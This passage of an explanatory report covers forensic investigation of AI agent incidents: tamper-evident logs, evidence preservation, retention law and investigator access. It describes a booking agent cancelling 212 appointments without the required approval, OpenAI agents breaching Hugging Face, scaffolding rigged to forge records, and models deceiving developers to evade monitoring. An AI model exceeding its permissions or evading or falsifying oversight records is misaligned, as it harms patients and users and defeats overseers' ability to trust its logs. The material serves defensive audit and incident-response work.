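| Cancellations the agent requested | 212 | 18 | 18 |
| Cancellations a clerk approved | 0 | 29 | 47 |
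| Cancellations the booking system made | 212 | 27 | 56 |

If someone changes the second record to 212 approvals and leaves the hashes alone, an investigator who repeats the calculation will get 47 where the log has 29. If they also replace 29 with 47, the third entry's hash no longer matches. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate every later hash, and the log would then end in 56 instead of 27. The toy function would miss some changes, because 97 approvals would give the same hash as none. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256 to prevent this.

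*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) proposed linking digital documents in this way. *Secure audit logs to support computer forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) dealt with logs on a machine that an attacker might take over. Such a log can protect the entries it received before the attacker took control, but nobody can rely on later entries. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) adopts this limit from Schneier and Kelsey.

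### Merkle trees

To check a chain of a million entries, an investigator has to recalculate a million hashes. With a Merkle tree, the investigator can check a single record quickly. To build the tree, software hashes every record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this until one hash remains, called the root.

To prove, for example, that record 3 belongs to a log of four records, the hospital supplies record 3, the hash of record 4, and the joint hash of records 1 and 2. The investigator hashes record 3, combines the result with the hash of record 4, combines that with the joint hash of records 1 and 2, and compares the final hash with the root.

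Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A million is slightly less than 2²⁰, so the proof for a log of a million records needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. The hospital could use such a proof to show a patient's lawyer the entry for booking 60954 without disclosing any other patient's entry.

*Right to History* (2026), a design for recording what agents do, cites a 2009 paper by Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof. The same method, the Merkle tree, is in everyday use in Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that records the certificates websites use to prove their identity.

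### Lodging the latest hash with an outsider

Someone with full control of a log can change a record and recalculate every hash after it, leaving a consistent chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' actions from a separate machine, acknowledges that this can be detected only by comparing the log with a copy of the latest hash held elsewhere. If the hospital's auditor already holds the number 27, the hospital cannot later pass off a log that ends in 56 as the original. The auditor receives only the hash, so learns nothing about the patients.

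The hospital has to lodge its hashes often. If it lodged them only on the hour, someone could rewrite the 09:14 entries until 10:00. The hospital could narrow that gap by lodging a hash every minute, or immediately after any bulk cancellation.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested how much each layer of protection adds. They tampered with a log of 10,000 synthetic events at ten positions and checked whether their software noticed:

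| Type of tampering | Hash chain | With Merkle trees added | With the root also lodged outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain alone missed changes to the final entry because no later hash covered it. Two versions of a log can each be internally consistent, so an organisation could show one to its insurer and another to a regulator unless an outsider held the original root hash.

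The researchers stored their roots on a public blockchain, at an estimated cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events. They consider this worthwhile mainly for organisations that have not agreed in advance on a neutral party. Those that have can use a timestamping service or a shared public log, which may be simpler and cheaper. The hospital and its supplier could name the neutral party in their existing contract.

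The hospital also needs a second copy of the log, in storage that the first copy's administrators cannot access, because a lodged hash can prove that a record existed but cannot restore it.

### Who controls the log

An outside hash does not protect against someone who controls what enters the log. The agent and its scaffolding should be able to add entries but not change or delete them. Booking system administrators should have no rights over the log store, and the people who run the log store should have no rights over the agent. Turning off logging should require two people and create an entry in a log that neither of them controls.

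In the hospital case, this separation would let investigators on 3 March use the permission record without first deciding whether they trusted the administrator who granted the permission, who is an important witness.

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log within the operator's own "trust domain" still requires trust in the operator. A log run by another hospital department would protect against one dishonest administrator, but less well against a director in charge of both departments.

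### What a sealed log cannot prove

A hash chain can show that an entry has not changed since the software wrote it, but the entry may have been false from the start. If the hospital's interface stores the clerk's click on "Acknowledge" as an approval, that false approval will still pass the chain's integrity check.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with aider, a coding agent. They added a hash chain to the record that aider's scaffolding keeps, then altered the scaffolding to write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had not produced. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

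Investigators cannot tell from a log alone whether it is complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example in which a firm hands over its agent's signed and hash-chained log. Every entry passes the check. The log contains three external emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed the log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account.

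Zhao also proves that no cryptographic check can close this gap. Zhao compares two histories that are the same except that, in the second, the agent also took a forbidden action that nobody logged. The entries, signatures and lodged hash are identical in both, so any test that uses only those materials must give the same result for both. Such a test therefore cannot establish that the agent followed the rules.

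Records can also have gaps when no one has been dishonest. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends several at once, the scaffolding rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but it records neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent rejected replies in 19 of 28 runs with one model, for this or one other reason. The records looked complete, and the researchers noticed the gaps only because they had kept a separate log outside the scaffolding.

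Such a second log is the best available remedy. Dai and colleagues logged the traffic between the scaffolding and the model, then checked the scaffolding's record against their log for omitted and fabricated entries. In one set of runs, with the rules fixed in advance, this method caught 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. AI models that had only the record to read did much worse. In a separate set of runs, one of the better models detected about half of the altered records.

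These were coding agents in a sandbox, where all the traffic passed through points the researchers controlled. An agent with several routes to the outside world would need a second log on each route. The researchers also used an AI model to review the source code of 16 agent frameworks, and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. A model from another company gave the same verdict on 15 of the 16 frameworks and partial credit to the other.

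When the hospital compares its activity log with the booking database, it should match individual cancellations, because the totals could be equal even if one entry is missing and another is false. The comparison works only if the agent cannot alter the database's history.

### The first hour

The outpatient manager recognised the danger at 09:40 on 3 March. From then on, the hospital should suspend deletion, copy the data that changes fastest, record who handles each copy, and only then make repairs.

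A preservation hold is an instruction that suspends the normal deletion of records that may be needed as evidence. Organisations can impose one without a court order. Evidence can be lost if they delay. For example, if the hospital kept full logs for only seven days, those from 24 February, when the agent first used its temporary permission, would expire on the day of the incident.

The hold has to cover automated deletion as well as staff. Emailing staff to keep everything will not stop a scheduled job that empties the log store at midnight, so someone has to switch off the job and check the next morning that it deleted nothing. The hold should cover records from the agent's introduction on 5 January onward, because investigators can discard irrelevant records later but cannot recover missing ones.

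The hospital should send the provider a similar request the same morning, listing the time and request number of each model call, because staff asked only to "keep all relevant data" would have to guess what is relevant.

Staff can then start taking snapshots. If a database administrator copied the bookings at 09:52, the copy would show them 38 minutes after the cancellations, including any freed slots that the system had since given to other patients. To recover the bookings as they stood before 09:14, investigators would have to work backwards through the database's history of changes, so staff need to save that history too.

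The chain of custody is the documented history of who held a piece of evidence and what they did with it. For the snapshot, it might begin like this:

| Time | Person | Action | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 09:52 | Database administrator | Exports the bookings and their change history to write-once storage; notes the command used | Calculated and lodged with the auditor |
| 3 March, 10:35 | Records officer | Takes control of the storage; removes the administrator's access | Matches |
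| 4 March, 14:00 | Records officer | Makes a working copy for the investigator | Matches |
| 4 March, 14:20 | Investigator | Receives the working copy; the original stays in storage | Matches |

The matching hashes show that nobody altered the data after 09:52. The record also includes the exact export command, because the hashes can't show whether the administrator exported the right tables. The investigator works only on the copy, since even opening a file can alter it.

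### What disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computer crime often follow an "order of volatility", which means collecting the most short-lived evidence first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a version for AI systems with nine layers:

| Layer, most short-lived first | Example from 3 March | Who could save it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Memory of the AI chips | The model's internal calculations for entry 4 | Whoever runs the model, with tools installed beforehand |
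| 2. Assembled context window | The system prompt, the request and 1,904 rows | Whoever runs the scaffolding, if it logs them |
| 3. Network and tool traffic in transit | The `cancel_bookings` call on its way to the database | Anyone already capturing the traffic |
| 4. Memory of the server running the agent | Unfinished tasks in the scaffolding | Whoever runs the server, until it restarts |
| 5. Logs of model calls | Times, requests and responses | Provider or hospital |
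| 6. Data the agent can search | The booking lists | Hospital |
| 7. Stored traces and agent memory | Earlier tool calls; saved notes | Whoever runs the scaffolding |
| 8. Model weights | The model version in use that morning | The model's developer |
| 9. Training data and history | Examples that taught the model what a duplicate is | The model's developer |

They advise investigators to first collect the most short-lived evidence they can still reach, even if more durable evidence would explain more. By 09:40, the first three layers for the 09:14 task would have been lost unless the software had already recorded them. An emergency copy can therefore start only at the fourth layer, and access to the first three depends on logging decisions made months earlier.

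Nobody has yet tested this proposed order on a range of real investigations, and it will not suit every organisation. An agent that rewrites its notes every few minutes can lose evidence from layer 7 long before the hospital deletes the logs in layer 5. The order also has no separate layer for the systems an agent acts on. The hospital might need to copy the waiting list first, because it changes whenever the system offers someone a freed slot. The hospital could make its own order by listing how long each record lasts before it is deleted or overwritten.

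Dehghantanha and Homayoun also describe a "volatility reachability inversion". The evidence that lasts longest, such as the weights and training data, is often the best for explaining a model's behaviour, but the provider usually holds it. The organisation first harmed has better access to the evidence that disappears fastest.

They illustrate this with an invented financial adviser agent that steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The advisory firm can freeze the data the agent searched, and the provider can preserve the weights. The regulator has only transcripts and the reported version name, and later learns that the provider has updated the model. Without model version attestation, the hospital would have a similar problem, so it should ask the provider in the first hour to keep the old version. The weights are near the bottom of the list, but a provider may replace a model without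 its customers knowing when.

The inversion applies mainly to causes inside the model. The leftover permission best explains the missing approval on 3 March, and the hospital had evidence of that permission all along.

### Stopping harm and keeping evidence

Almost any repair changes something that investigators may want to examine, but waiting for them could mean that more patients lose their appointments. Preventing harm has to come first. This conflicts less with preserving evidence than it seems to, because stopping a system and repairing it are separate steps, and most of the damage to evidence comes from the repair.

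| Action | Evidence it could destroy | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the agent's right to cancel without approval | The account's settings at 09:14 | Export the settings first, or block the tool instead |
| Restart the scaffolding | Unfinished tasks and anything else in memory | Pause the server and save its memory |
| Restore Monday night's backup | The agent's changes, and every genuine booking made since | Copy the database, then restore the 212 bookings individually |
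| Delete a misleading note from the agent's memory | Part of what the model received | Export the note with its author, time and earlier versions |
| Switch to a newer model | The chance to run the agent as it was | Ask the provider to keep the old version available |

The hospital's administrator removed the permission at 10:00, eight minutes after the snapshot. Waiting until after the snapshot preserved the evidence but left the agent able to cancel more bookings in the meantime. It would have been better to block `cancel_bookings` and pause offers to the waiting list at 09:41. Neither step would have altered a booking or the agent's recorded permissions, and staff could then have taken the snapshot without putting more patients at risk.

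Sometimes there is no time for a snapshot, for example if an agent is sending out confidential files and nobody can stop it without cutting the power. Staff should then cut the power and write down what they did, when they did it, and what they could see on the screen. This record makes it much easier for investigators to allow for any changes the shutdown caused.

Evidence is often in greater danger after the emergency is over, when people want to tidy up. At OpenAI, clean-up destroyed evidence by removing some messages. In some cases the law also forbids a provider from altering a system before the authorities know about the incident. A simple safeguard is to require the person in charge of the evidence to confirm that the snapshots are complete before anyone begins a repair.

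### Crash data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

A lawsuit over a fatal crash shows how a company can hold evidence for years while telling investigators that it does not exist. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour while McGee bent down to look for a dropped phone. It hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

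The car's computer had packaged its camera and sensor data into a single file, which Tesla calls a snapshot. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car uploaded the file to Tesla immediately after the crash, and Tesla's servers sent back an automatic confirmation. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally did.

The plaintiffs began asking for the crash data in May 2023. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla explained that it had searched its servers by two identifiers, one for the car's computer and one for the trip, found no snapshot under either, and concluded that the car had never sent it. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the entire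 snapshot and evidence that the upload had succeeded.

The car in effect held a second log, which contradicted the conclusion Tesla had drawn from its own index. A failed search shows only that one method found nothing. Tesla could have discovered its mistake earlier by comparing the uploads cars reported with the files it could find on its servers.

The car's computers had a poor chain of custody. About two months after the crash, a police investigator took them to a Tesla service centre, where a technician tried to retrieve the data. The technician testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer. Tesla later acknowledged that this computer had transmitted data during the visit, and withdrew the testimony. Alan Moore, an engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, explained that switching the computer on endangered the snapshot because it started automatic processes, which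 could include software updates, in the same storage.

In 2024, Tesla proposed switching the computer on to see what it contained. A hacker working with the plaintiffs objected, and the two sides eventually agreed on terms for access to the data. The hacker worked from a forensic copy of the storage, which includes deleted files, and found the snapshot within minutes. A file marked for deletion stays in storage until other data overwrites it. This one had survived for more than five years, but an update could have overwritten it at any time.

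The two sides still disagree about whether Tesla hid the data. Electrek (2025) describes years of deception. But in April 2025, Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had wilfully withheld information or tried to destroy it. She called its failure negligent and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' related costs. At the trial that summer, a Tesla engineer's testimony suggested that someone at the company had probably deleted the copy in its central database. That testimony is hard to reconcile with the court's finding, and Tesla's statement, that the data was on its servers all along. A protected log of who had opened, moved or deleted the file could have resolved the contradiction.

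The recovered snapshot was useful to both sides. A video made from it shows the software detecting a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead. At 62 miles per hour, a car covers those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Tesla argued that an attentive driver would have had time to react, while the plaintiffs pointed out that the car had given no warning that the road was ending.

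In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $243 million. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), $200 million of that was punitive. Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting Tesla on 9 July, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending that summer.

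### The lost recording of Flight 1282

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of Alaska Airlines Flight 1282, a Boeing 737 MAX 9, soon after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The crew landed safely and everyone survived. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the latest two hours of sound and went on running after the landing, so it had recorded over the emergency by the time a maintenance crew went to secure it.

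Recorders of this type work better for disasters than for near misses. As the FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) explains, a catastrophic accident cuts the electrical power, which stops the recorder and preserves the previous two hours. After a less serious event the power stays on, and the recording survives only if someone switches the recorder off in time. Software that keeps only its most recent logs has the same weakness, because an agent that makes an unnoticed mistake keeps running, and its new logs overwrite the old ones.

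The problem was well known before Flight 1282. In July 2017, an Air Canada crew approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway. The aircraft descended to 100 feet and flew over two others before it began to climb. The recorder overwrote the crew's conversation before the airline's officials understood how serious the event was. In 2018, the NTSB recommended 25-hour recorders for new aircraft and listed 14 cases since 2003 in which recordings were lost before investigators could use them. By the end of January 2024, it had counted at least 14 more cases.

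The FAA had proposed the change in December 2023, a month before Flight 1282. Congress made it law in May 2024, and the FAA published its final rule on 2 February 2026. Airliners built from 16 May 2025 need 25-hour recorders, and smaller aircraft have later deadlines. Europe has required 25-hour recorders on large new aircraft since 2021. The FAA estimated that a 25-hour recorder costs at most $5,209 more than a two-hour one, so cost does little to justify the delay.

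The rule for new aircraft would not have covered the Flight 1282 aircraft, which Boeing delivered in October 2023. PolicyRisk's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) notes that the 2024 law separately requires airlines to refit existing aircraft by 2030.

A longer recording gives people more time to notice an event, but someone still has to stop the recorder or copy the data before the 25 hours run out. A longer recording also would not have answered the main question about Flight 1282. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel and closed it without refitting the bolts that secured it. Boeing could find no record of who had done the work, and its security cameras had long since recorded over the footage.

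## How long records are kept, and who may see them

The patient who lost booking 60954 might learn only in October that the missed visit to the fracture clinic had let a bone set badly. By then the hospital and its provider may both have deleted the log of 3 March. Keeping every log for years would prevent this. Storage is cheap for a hospital, so the main reason to delete logs is privacy. Entry 3 alone lists 1,904 bookings, and the agent left 1,692 of them untouched. As long as the hospital keeps that list, those patients' details could leak or reach lawyers in an unrelated case.

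### What providers keep by default

In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies, and otherwise as the law required. OpenAI's policy that year was also to keep most content sent through its API for 30 days, and the company removed a ChatGPT conversation within 30 days of the user deleting it. Google's terms for its Gemini API allowed storage for 55 days. Companies often revise these periods, so investigators need the terms that applied on the date of the incident.

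| Arrangement | Last date the provider would hold the content from 3 March |
|---|---|
| Zero retention | 3 March |
| 30 days | 2 April |
| 55 days | 27 April |
| Two years, for detected violations | 3 March, two years later |

The two-year period would probably not help the hospital. Its purpose is to help catch customers who misuse a model, and the booking desk had not broken any usage policy. An investigator who started in October would have only the hospital's own log and whatever the provider had saved for another reason.

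OpenAI and Anthropic also offer zero-retention contracts to approved customers, under which they do not store content unless the law requires it. A hospital has good reason to want one because its prompts contain patients' details. But the provider then has no copy that investigators could compare with the hospital's log to find omissions or false entries. Ezell and colleagues accept that a fuller investigation may be impossible in such cases, and suggest strict eligibility rules to reduce misuse. Those rules would do little about honest mistakes by the customers most likely to qualify, such as hospitals. A deployer with such a contract therefore needs a complete log of its own.

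### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets minimum periods for "high-risk" systems. These are systems with a safety role in certain regulated products, which Annex I lists, and systems for sensitive uses, which Annex III lists. Annex III includes emergency patient triage but not ordinary scheduling, so the booking agent may fall outside it. If the agent did count as high-risk, these duties would matter most to investigators:

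| Article | Who | Duty | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically | The system's lifetime |
| 18 | Provider | Keep technical documentation, quality-management documents and the declaration of conformity available to authorities | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control | Appropriate to the system's purpose, and at least six months |
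| 26 | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control | The same |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance in use, under a written plan | The system's lifetime |

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires logs of events relevant to spotting risks or substantial modifications, to monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's own monitoring. It lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, a provider could argue that "cancel_bookings: 212 cancelled" is a sufficient entry, although it omits the patient list and the reasoning.

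Six months is the minimum period for keeping logs, but an organisation that treats it as the standard could delete the log of 3 March on 3 September. activeMind.legal's *Article 19* also lets other laws, particularly data protection law, set a different period. The documentation is kept far longer than the logs, so an investigator three years later could still learn how the provider had designed the agent, but might not be able to find out what it did on the morning of 3 March.

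The phrase "under their control" leaves another gap. If the supplier had bought its model from another company, that company might hold logs without being the provider of the high-risk system, so Article 19 would not apply to it. Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the supplier needs to comply with the Act. The hospital should ask whether that agreement covers logs, and should also check its own arrangements for keeping them. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* observes that most mid-market companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that the policies cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

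### Reporting a serious incident

Providers of high-risk systems have to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occurred. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets these limits, counted from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

| Serious incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
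| A person's death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

These deadlines are outer limits. In the 15-day category, for instance, the provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. It may send an incomplete report first and the rest later.

The reporting period starts when someone becomes aware of the harm, but the retention period starts when the software writes the log. If the patient's injury came to light on 1 October, the provider could meet the deadline by reporting it on 16 October, but both companies would have lawfully deleted the evidence six weeks earlier.

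After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay. It must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This gives evidence only limited protection, because the provider does not need the authorities' permission and the rule does not cover a repair by the hospital's administrator.

A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider immediately. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26* shows that if the deployer cannot reach the provider, Article 73 applies to the deployer instead, with the necessary adaptations. For medical devices, the reporting duty under Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, because device law has its own system for reporting injuries.

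The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on serious AI incidents by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft after the 2026 amendments.

### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the logging and retention duties. Under the text on EUR-Lex, Articles 12, 18, 19 and 26 apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The amendments also give the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plans that Article 72 requires.

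The Omnibus did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for incident reports. On paper, providers must therefore report incidents for at least 16 months before anyone has to keep the logs. However, the reporting duty is itself doubtful, because the Omnibus did postpone most of the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

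The Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If the booking agent were high-risk, a public hospital that introduced it in January 2026 and never significantly changed its design might therefore have no duty under the Act to keep its logs before August 2030.

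### What the code of practice adds

General-purpose models come under separate rules. The EU's code of practice, which providers may choose to sign, gives more detail on incidents involving models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a report should cover any failure or circumvention of the provider's safeguards and any related patterns found in monitoring, which can include data on near misses. If information is missing at first, the provider has to record that.

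Signatories also agree to keep the documentation they gather on serious incidents for at least five years, ten times the Act's minimum for logs. This commitment covers only what the provider has gathered about an incident it recognised, so a log that expired before anyone complained would still be lost.

### State laws, China and automated driving

Reporting an incident to an authority does not preserve the records behind the report, and American state laws contain much more about reporting than about evidence.

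California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most of the definition of such an incident concerns actual harm, such as deaths or injuries after someone steals a model's weights. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such deception and materially increases catastrophic risk.

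New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same definition but a 72-hour deadline. An earlier version tied incidents to thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

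The retention rule in SB 53 covers a different kind of record. A developer that redacts its published safety documents must keep the unredacted versions for five years. The audits in Illinois may encourage developers to keep better logs, since auditors will ask for evidence, but an annual audit could easily come after a 30-day log has expired. None of these laws would apply to the hospital, which deploys a model but does not develop one.

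China's 2023 rules on synthetic media require providers to remove illegal or harmful content, preserve records and report promptly to the authorities, according to Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025).

Rules for a single industry can be more specific about the evidence. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping in cars, lists the events a car must record, including the system switching on or off, a request for the driver to take over, an emergency manoeuvre and a detected collision. The car must have room for 2,500 entries, roughly six months of use, and overwrites the oldest first. That period is about the same as the AI Act's minimum, but under Regulation 157 investigators know in advance which events should be in the record.

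These entries reveal little about the driver, so keeping them poses little risk to privacy. They can show who or what was in control, but not why the software misjudged a pedestrian. A similar list for booking agents could include permission changes, approvals and cancellations. Those records would have explained the missing approval on 3 March, but not the confusion over patient numbers.

### *The New York Times v. OpenAI*

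In the best-known case of a court overriding a provider's deletion policy, The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023 over the use of its articles to train AI models. The newspaper and other plaintiffs wanted to search ChatGPT's outputs for copies of their work, and worried that OpenAI was deleting relevant conversations.

On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it. The order covered ordinary free and paid ChatGPT accounts and API customers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise customers or API customers with a zero-retention contract. Individuals who had deleted their chats, trusting OpenAI's promise to erase them, therefore lost the most protection.

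OpenAI objected that the order was far too broad and forced it to break its commitments to users. Some users tried and failed to intervene in the case. On 26 June, District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's challenge. The company said it was storing the data separately and that only a small, audited legal and security team could open it. These measures limited who could read the conversations, but users still could not have them deleted.

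The parties later agreed to end the order, and OpenAI's duty to save new conversations in bulk stopped on 26 September 2025. The company returned to its normal deletion periods, but it had to keep the data it had already saved and continue saving data from accounts the plaintiffs had identified.

The dispute then turned to whether the plaintiffs could see the records. In November 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give them a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI argued that 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. Judge Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

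The case shows that a court can override a company's promise to delete conversations after 30 days, but a company cannot hand over conversations it never stored. An incident investigation seldom needs an order this broad. The hospital could name the few sessions it wanted its provider to save, whereas the publishers did not know which conversations contained their articles. The New York order applied only to data that still existed, so it could not recover conversations that OpenAI had deleted before May.

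### Compromises between privacy and evidence

Ezell and colleagues recommend storing complete logs for a short initial period and extending it if an incident needs investigation. They would also allow longer periods from the start for riskier uses, such as agents that help with financial decisions or can make purchases through users' accounts. The short initial period protects most users' privacy, because most sessions never cause a problem and their logs need not be kept longer.

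It fails if nobody notices the incident in time. The support desk closed the clerk's ticket of 27 February as user error. If the agent had made no more mistakes, a 30-day limit would have erased the logs of those three cancellations on 29 March, so a patient who complained in April would have been too late. The hospital could reduce this risk by automatically extending the period for any session mentioned in a complaint, whatever the support desk decides.

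Encryption with separately held keys allows logs to be kept longer with less exposure. The hospital would keep the encrypted logs, and its data protection officer or an outside trustee would hold the key. Neither could read the logs alone. Destroying the key would also make every copy unreadable, including forgotten backups. But losing the key by accident would destroy the evidence too, and a court could order the trustee to hand over the key.

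Pseudonyms replace names and numbers with codes, while a separate table links the codes to real people. The method of assigning codes matters in the hospital's case because two people share patient number 40117. If the software gives each person a different code, the log will show two unrelated patients, hiding the collision that misled the agent. Assigning one code to each patient number would keep the collision visible. Investigators need to know how the software created the codes, and may need the original numbers to test their explanation of the incident.

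Redaction has the same problem, since blacking out every patient number also removes the likely cause. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in the incident report and keeping the full versions for investigators who need them.

Removing obvious identifiers also protects people less than it appears to. In *A False Sense of Privacy* (2025), Xin and colleagues tested sanitised medical texts and chatbot conversations. They simulated an attacker who used a few harmless facts about a person to find the matching record, then measured how much more the record revealed. Microsoft's commercial tool for removing personal details failed to protect 74% of the information in the medical texts. Differential privacy, which adds a measured amount of randomness, gave better protection but made the text much less useful.

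The 74% is a share of information, not of people identified. The medical texts were exam questions about patients, not hospital files, and the attacker already had some knowledge. But a patient's neighbour or employer may well have such knowledge. Someone who knows that a colleague broke a wrist in February and sees a specialist for glaucoma could search a "de-identified" booking list for that combination.

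Under supervised access, an investigator reads the logs on the hospital's premises or through a controlled connection, and takes away only the findings and the few entries that support them. The hospital doesn't have to publish the logs or send out copies. Ezell and colleagues suggest on-site programmes or specially built interfaces for examining a model's internal workings, with technical help from the developer. Supervised access makes the investigation somewhat less independent, because the organisation under investigation controls the working environment and may choose which tools work there. An outside supervisor and a log of the investigator's own searches would help.

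A hospital could reasonably combine these measures by keeping full logs for six months and any log connected with a complaint for several years, with the key held elsewhere. It could keep the short record of permissions, approvals and cancellations longer than either, using coded patient numbers.

### Who can demand the records

An investigator's access limits how confident the findings can be. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels:

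- With **white-box** access, investigators have the model's weights, training data and development records, and can test causes inside the model.
- With **grey-box** access, they have the logs, prompts and tool calls, but not the weights or training data. A deployer is usually in this position. It can reconstruct events and replay the parts it controls, but can offer only probable explanations for the model's behaviour.
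- With **black-box** access, they have only the inputs, outputs and other behaviour visible from outside. An external regulator often starts here, and its conclusions carry the least weight.

The levels are simplified, since an investigator may have the logs but not the system prompt. Dehghantanha and Homayoun find no standard way for providers to disclose evidence to outsiders, so a regulator's access may depend on the provider's cooperation or on legal powers.

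The Omnibus gives the EU's AI Office strong powers of this kind. The office can order a company to provide access to its AI system and explain it. It can also inspect premises, copy or seal records, and order the company to retain all data the office considers necessary to assess compliance with the Act. Such a retention order resembles a court's preservation order but doesn't require a lawsuit.

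These powers mainly cover systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, developed the underlying model, and systems within very large online platforms and search engines. If the hospital's supplier had bought its model from an unrelated company, national authorities would be responsible instead. The retention power is also meant for checking compliance with the Act, but an investigator may need records that have no bearing on compliance, such as the support desk's reason for closing a ticket.

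### The argument over independent investigations

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that Zaheed Kara published in September 2026, argues that current rules do not reliably lead to independent investigations. Its main example is an incident in which OpenAI's agents breached the Hugging Face platform. Officials in California said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an outside investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. A limited, voluntary investigation produced useful findings but left important questions open.

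GovAI recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and wants reporting to cover models in training, testing and internal use. It also asks lawmakers to specify what data frontier developers must preserve, and to require more reliable ways of identifying which agent took an action. To encourage early and candid reports, it proposes trials of "safe harbour" arrangements, which give some legal protection to those who report. Developers would then have to plan how to fix the failures, and someone would check that they did.

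The example supports the argument well because the companies' incident was public, and still no one had a duty to investigate it independently. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens, since any count leaves out unreported incidents.

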